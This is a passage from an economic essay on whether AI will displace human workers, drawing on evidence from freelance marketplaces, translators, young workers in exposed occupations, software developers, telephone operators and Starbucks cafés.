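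Therapists could also treat many more people by supervising machines. The Swedish researchers estimate that written feedback usually takes about 20 minutes per patient per week, so a psychologist who spends 30 hours a week on it can look after 90 patients. In their trial, a psychologist read each AI message before it went out. If that takes two minutes per patient per week, the same psychologist can look after 900. Employment would stay level only if ten times as many people signed up, which is conceivable when so many go untreated. However, the psychologist in the trial did not change any of the messages, and a health service that noticed this would soon ask whether it needed to pay a psychologist to read them.

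### Who would still pay for a person

Most people do not pay the full price of a therapist or a teacher themselves. Suppose a course of eight sessions with a therapist costs $1,200, and a machine that works equally well costs an insurer almost nothing. Today the patient pays $20 a session, or $160, and the insurer pays the rest. If the insurer covered only the machine, a patient who wanted a human therapist would have to pay the full $1,200. Suppose also that everybody would give up the same share of a year's income to have a human therapist. The table gives the lowest income at which someone would choose the human therapist.

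| Share of income people would give up | Insurer covers the therapist | Insurer covers only the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $16,000 | $120,000 |
| 2% | $8,000 | $60,000 |
| 4% | $4,000 | $30,000 |

When the insurer pays, almost everyone chooses the therapist. When patients pay for themselves and will spend 1% of their income on a human therapist, only those with high incomes do, although nobody's feelings have changed. Human therapy would become a luxury in the economist's sense, as Imas predicts, but with far fewer customers. If a third of patients remained, each would have to buy three times as many sessions to keep the same number of therapists in work. Therapists could win back some patients and keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. At $50 a session, the whole course would cost $400, and the income threshold at 1% would fall to $40,000.

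The same could happen in schools, though less visibly. A district that bought machine tutors could save money without dismissals if it let classes grow from 25 pupils to 30, which would remove one teaching post in six. It could tell parents, perhaps truthfully, that their children were getting more individual help than before. Parents who disliked the change and had the money could pay for a school with classes of 15. As with the insurer, the district's decision, more than the parents' feelings, would determine how many teachers had work.

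No participant in the empathy experiments had to pay for a human reply, so the results cannot show where such thresholds lie. They do suggest that the buyers who remain will want particular people. Patients who chose a stranger were disappointed, and the 82% who would rather discuss personal matters with a human were probably thinking of somebody they knew. A therapist, nanny or teacher who stays with a family for years is in a much better position than one the family doesn't know. Care agencies that send a different aide every morning, and schools that rely on substitute teachers, already provide the kind of human contact that a machine can most easily replace.

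## What has happened where machines are already cheaper

In the empathy experiments a human reply cost no more than a machine's, so nobody had to decide how much extra to pay for a person. Clients of freelance writers have faced that decision since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the cost of a rough draft fell to almost nothing, and translators' clients have faced it for longer. Most of these clients are businesses that never meet the person they pay. Their choices help show how fast buyers switch to machines when little except quality ties them to a person, but are a poor guide to demand for nurses.

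### Freelancers

Many businesses have stopped buying work on freelance marketplaces. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to track what thousands of firms spent from 2021 to 2025 on seven of these marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and on OpenAI and Anthropic. More than half of the firms that bought work on the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later. The marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%.

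Stevens also compared heavy and light buyers of freelance work to estimate how much the firms saved. Among firms that he describes as having spent at least three quarters of their money on freelancers, each dollar cut from freelance spending came with 3 cents of extra spending on AI. He calls this a 20- to 25-fold saving, but 3 cents to the dollar would be 33-fold. His estimates of the two changes, a fall of 15 percentage points for freelancers and a rise of 0.8 points for AI, imply about 19-fold. Among firms that had spent between half and three quarters of their money on freelancers, the figure was 30 cents, a roughly threefold saving. Stevens thinks the true saving lies between the two groups' estimates.

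Even threefold could be too high, because the calculation treats all the missing freelance spending as work that AI took over. A firm that hired its freelancer permanently, or began paying her directly to avoid the marketplace's fee, would look the same in the records as one that replaced her with ChatGPT. The calculation also leaves out the time employees spend writing prompts and correcting the results. Firms that put most of their money into freelancers in one quarter of 2022 may have been in an unusual phase, such as launching a product, and would probably have spent less later anyway. Freelance work is often a one-off purchase, so some buyers would have left without AI, but Stevens doesn't report how many used to drop out over three years before ChatGPT existed.

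Job posts, which depend less on how firms pay, moved in the same direction. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Ozge Demirci and two colleagues found that posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work, and posts for image creation fell by 17%. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), Chin, Kala and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, compared posts on Upwork with what people use ChatGPT for. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Their share of all posts kept falling over the following year, from 1.84% to 1.27%.

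Chin and colleagues sorted 63 categories of work by how heavily people use ChatGPT for them. If clients were replacing freelancers with AI, one would expect a category's share of posts to fall where ChatGPT use was heavy and rise where it was light. This happened in 43 categories, compared with about 32 expected by chance, so the pattern is real but loose. Six categories gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use, and fourteen lost share despite light use.

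Freelancers' pay per job fell along with the number of jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe research in which, after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, so the average job paid about 3% less. Increased competition may explain the lower pay. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) reports that in the fields ChatGPT affected most, jobs disappeared faster than freelancers left, so each remaining job attracted more bids.

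Freelancers who work with AI may have done better. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price posts asking for AI skills or tools had budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month. These budgets may not mean higher hourly pay, because the projects combined slightly more tasks and the posts don't include how long the work will take.

Some clients who still hire freelancers may be buying machine work without knowing it. If a freelancer has ChatGPT write an article and doesn't tell the client, the marketplace records a purchase of human writing. These records therefore don't show which clients insist on a human writer and which only want an article.

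### Translators

Cheap machine translation arrived years before ChatGPT. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets after the launch of the Google Translate mobile app. They found that translator employment fell in the areas that used the app more, as did demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs. In *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, Qiao and colleagues (2023) studied freelance translation after ChatGPT came out. They matched translators on an online marketplace with similar freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT could not do. In a sample of 2,276 workers, translators took on fewer translation jobs than the comparison group would suggest, and their earnings from such jobs fell by 29.7%.

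That is about six times the fall in earnings for freelance writers, which fits the theory. A client who needs a manual in Spanish mostly wants the meaning carried over, so the machine is a closer substitute and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher.

Official American figures show a much smaller decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 jobs in 2025, and Slator, a news site for the language industry, reports the Bureau's earlier estimate of 78,300 for 2023. According to the same sources, the self-employed share fell from 32% to 28%, which implies that most or all of the lost jobs were among the self-employed.

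| US interpreters and translators | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 78,300 | 73,900 | −6% |
| Employees | about 53,200 | about 53,200 | 0% |
| Self-employed | about 25,100 | about 20,700 | −17% |

The self-employed seem to have taken nearly all the loss, although the Bureau's estimates for different years are not strictly comparable and the shares are rounded. They are the easiest to drop, since a client only has to stop sending work. Many employees interpret face to face in hospitals, schools and courts, and most states require court interpreters to be certified. Because the figures combine interpreters with translators, the loss among people who translate text is probably larger than 6%.

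Median pay for employees was $60,170 in May 2025, only $230 more than a year earlier, which is a cut after inflation. The year before, it had risen by 5%. These figures also leave out the self-employed, who are the most likely to have lost income, but surveys include them. In 2024, 36% of British translators surveyed said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income, according to The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). ELIA (2025), a language-industry association, discusses a 2025 European survey in which most respondents blamed AI and machine translation for lower rates.

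Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Many respondents reported lost work and clients who insisted on AI tools. Fewer reported that clients had come back after a bad experience with AI. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of these tools and 53% were not. Only 175 of the association's roughly 2,750 members finished the survey, and translators with a grievance may have been more likely to take part.

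Most of the Quebec translators who stayed have shifted from translating to post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft. If correcting a page takes a third as long as translating it, clients would have to order three times as many pages to keep the same number of translators busy. A client who still pays a post-editor is buying a machine translation with some human checking, and may buy less checking as the drafts improve.

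### Young people in exposed jobs

Most people who do written or analytical work are employees, and employers can respond to AI without dismissing any of them. The clearest sign of such a response is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. The study used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could affect.

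Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

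The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs. Base pay and starting pay for new young hires also followed much the same trend in both. Freelancers lost both work and pay because they renegotiate their price with every job, whereas an employer rarely cuts a salary and can leave a post unfilled instead. Salaries may fall later, and the ADP figures leave out bonuses and shares, which employers can cut more quietly.

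Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI is best at replacing knowledge that people learn from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things nobody has written down. Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude support this explanation to some extent. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work through tasks with it.

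### Whether AI or interest rates caused the gap

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, so firms hire less. According to a Brookings review, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, and they argue that the timing fits interest rates better than AI. Morgan Frank and colleagues found similar results. Using a government household survey, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. The review finds the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

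Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations by adjusting for each in turn. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | −17.8 |
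| How much of the work people do from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing, but the test has a weakness that Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Its measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected software companies and consultancies. Timing is better evidence for their view, because the gap between exposed and least exposed occupations kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Over-hiring during the pandemic doesn't explain the decline well either. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, had lost that gain by November 2022, and then lost about 17 points more. If firms had only been undoing the pandemic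 boom, the decline should have stopped in 2022.

Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the rest could be due to chance. The education adjustment is also hard to interpret, because exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for college removes part of AI's effect. But the unadjusted gap would include harm that AI didn't cause if something else went wrong for recent graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic.

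The ADP sample also differs from the country because it contains more large firms and more exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points among ADP's clients but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's national survey, where it could be zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to modelling choices. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but these data don't establish whether it accounts for a little or most of it.

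A weak job market makes the question harder to answer. American employers added about 74,000 jobs a month over the past year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. In November they cut jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), though unemployment fell to 4%. When firms across the economy hire and dismiss few people, first-time job seekers suffer most, with or without AI. Company statements don't settle the matter because, as the Brookings review points out, a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit hiring too many people.

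A longer comparison is more encouraging for workers. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that occupations in which people can apply AI the most gained both jobs and pay overall between 2019 and 2024. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and it ended before AI agents were very useful at work.

### Software developers

Software is the usual example of a product with elastic demand, and Richmond's estimates support this. Under Bessen's rule, cheaper code should therefore lead firms to order so much more software that they need more programmers. The United States had 1.72 million software developers in 2025, with median pay of $135,980, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. It projects that their number will grow 10% by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations.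 The computer scientist Daniel Lemire notes in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021.

Employment growth doesn't prove that demand is elastic, however, because demand for software was growing before AI. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto found that employment in coding-heavy occupations has kept growing, but that growth slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release. The growth rate has nearly halved, according to The Decoder. Crane and Soto also found that slow growth in the industries where coders work did not explain the slowdown.

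Under Bessen's rule, the slowdown is hard to reconcile with elastic demand. Suppose firms would have bought 5% more software each year at unchanged prices, so that programmer employment would have risen by 16% in three years without AI. Suppose also that AI raises output per programmer by 50% over those three years and prices fall to match.

| Product elasticity of software | Change in programmer employment over three years |
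|---|---|
| 0.8 | +7% |
| 1 | +16% |
| 1.5 | +42% |

If the elasticity were above 1, AI should have made employment grow faster. Instead, employment grew at about half its old rate, which looks more like an elasticity of 0.8. But firms had other reasons to slow hiring. An economist at the job site Indeed blamed part of the weak hiring in technology on overstaffing after the pandemic, according to CIO Dive. AI may also have raised programmers' output by much less than 50% in the first years, and firms may have kept some of their savings as profit instead of lowering prices.

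Software job postings on Indeed were 14% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, and more than 47% of them mentioned AI, Fortune reports. In June, software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs were about the same as before the pandemic, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. If the recovery continues while coding agents take over more of the work, it will be the best evidence so far that demand for software is elastic enough to protect programmers' jobs. Elastic demand would not necessarily protect beginners, because a firm that wants ten times as much software may still prefer one experienced developer directing agents to five new graduates.

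### Telephone operators

Automating telephone exchanges took decades. In the early twentieth century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the American telephone network. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Cities switched over at different times, so the economists could compare places that had already automated with places that had not.

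Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring. Ten years later, the women who had been operators at the time of the switch were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or not working.

In the ADP records, by contrast, newcomers have fared worst and experienced workers have kept their jobs. The difference probably comes from how much of the work was automated at once. AT&T automated an exchange all at once, which left its operators with nothing to do. Language models have so far automated only parts of jobs, so firms have kept the staff who know the rest and hired fewer beginners. If AI became able to do whole jobs, experienced workers could also be left with nothing to do.

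AT&T decided when each city would change to dialling, and callers had little say. In the same way, an insurer or a school district may decide whether people see a therapist or a chatbot. Some callers may well have liked talking to an operator, but that could save the operators' jobs only if AT&T saw a profit in keeping them.

The case also shows that a technology's first few years can be a poor guide to its later effects. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s, but AT&T did not finish installing it until nearly a century later. Four years after AT&T began, most operators were still at work. AI should spread faster, because a firm can start using it without rewiring a city, but four years after ChatGPT it is still too early to assume that the effects have levelled off.

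### Cafés and restaurants

Restaurant customers have kept choosing to be served by people for more than a century. In 1902 Horn & Hardart opened an Automat in Philadelphia, where customers put coins in a slot and took their food from behind a glass door. The chain became famous in New York for good, cheap coffee without a waiter or a tip. Its last Automat closed in 1991, and the United States still has more than two million waiters.

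This supports Imas's view less than it seems to. The Automat replaced only the waiter, and people still cooked behind the wall, so the savings were limited. Many of its customers also went to fast-food chains, which don't have waiters either. People who wanted to be served paid more than those who accepted less service for a cheap lunch, as they do today. Counter staff kept their jobs partly because no machine could take an order and hand over a hamburger as quickly.

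Starbucks is a more recent case, and baristas are one of Imas's main examples of relational workers. The company had been cutting staff hours in its cafés while installing faster equipment. On a call with investors in April 2025, its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said the equipment had not made up for the missing staff as the company had hoped. Starbucks then slowed the spread of the equipment and said it would spend more than $500 million on extra hours for baristas. In the last quarter of 2025, sales at American cafés open for at least a year rose by 4%, after a long decline.

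Niccol's statement is about a machine that did part of the job. The new equipment could blend a drink faster, but someone still had to take the order, make the rest of the drink and hand it over, so customers waited longer when fewer people were on shift. Starbucks said it wanted warmer service, but it also aimed to serve customers within four minutes and introduced software to set the order in which baristas make drinks. It changed its menu and closed weaker cafés in the same period, so the extra staff can't be the only reason for the recovery. The sales figures would look the same whether customers had missed the baristas or only wanted their coffee sooner.
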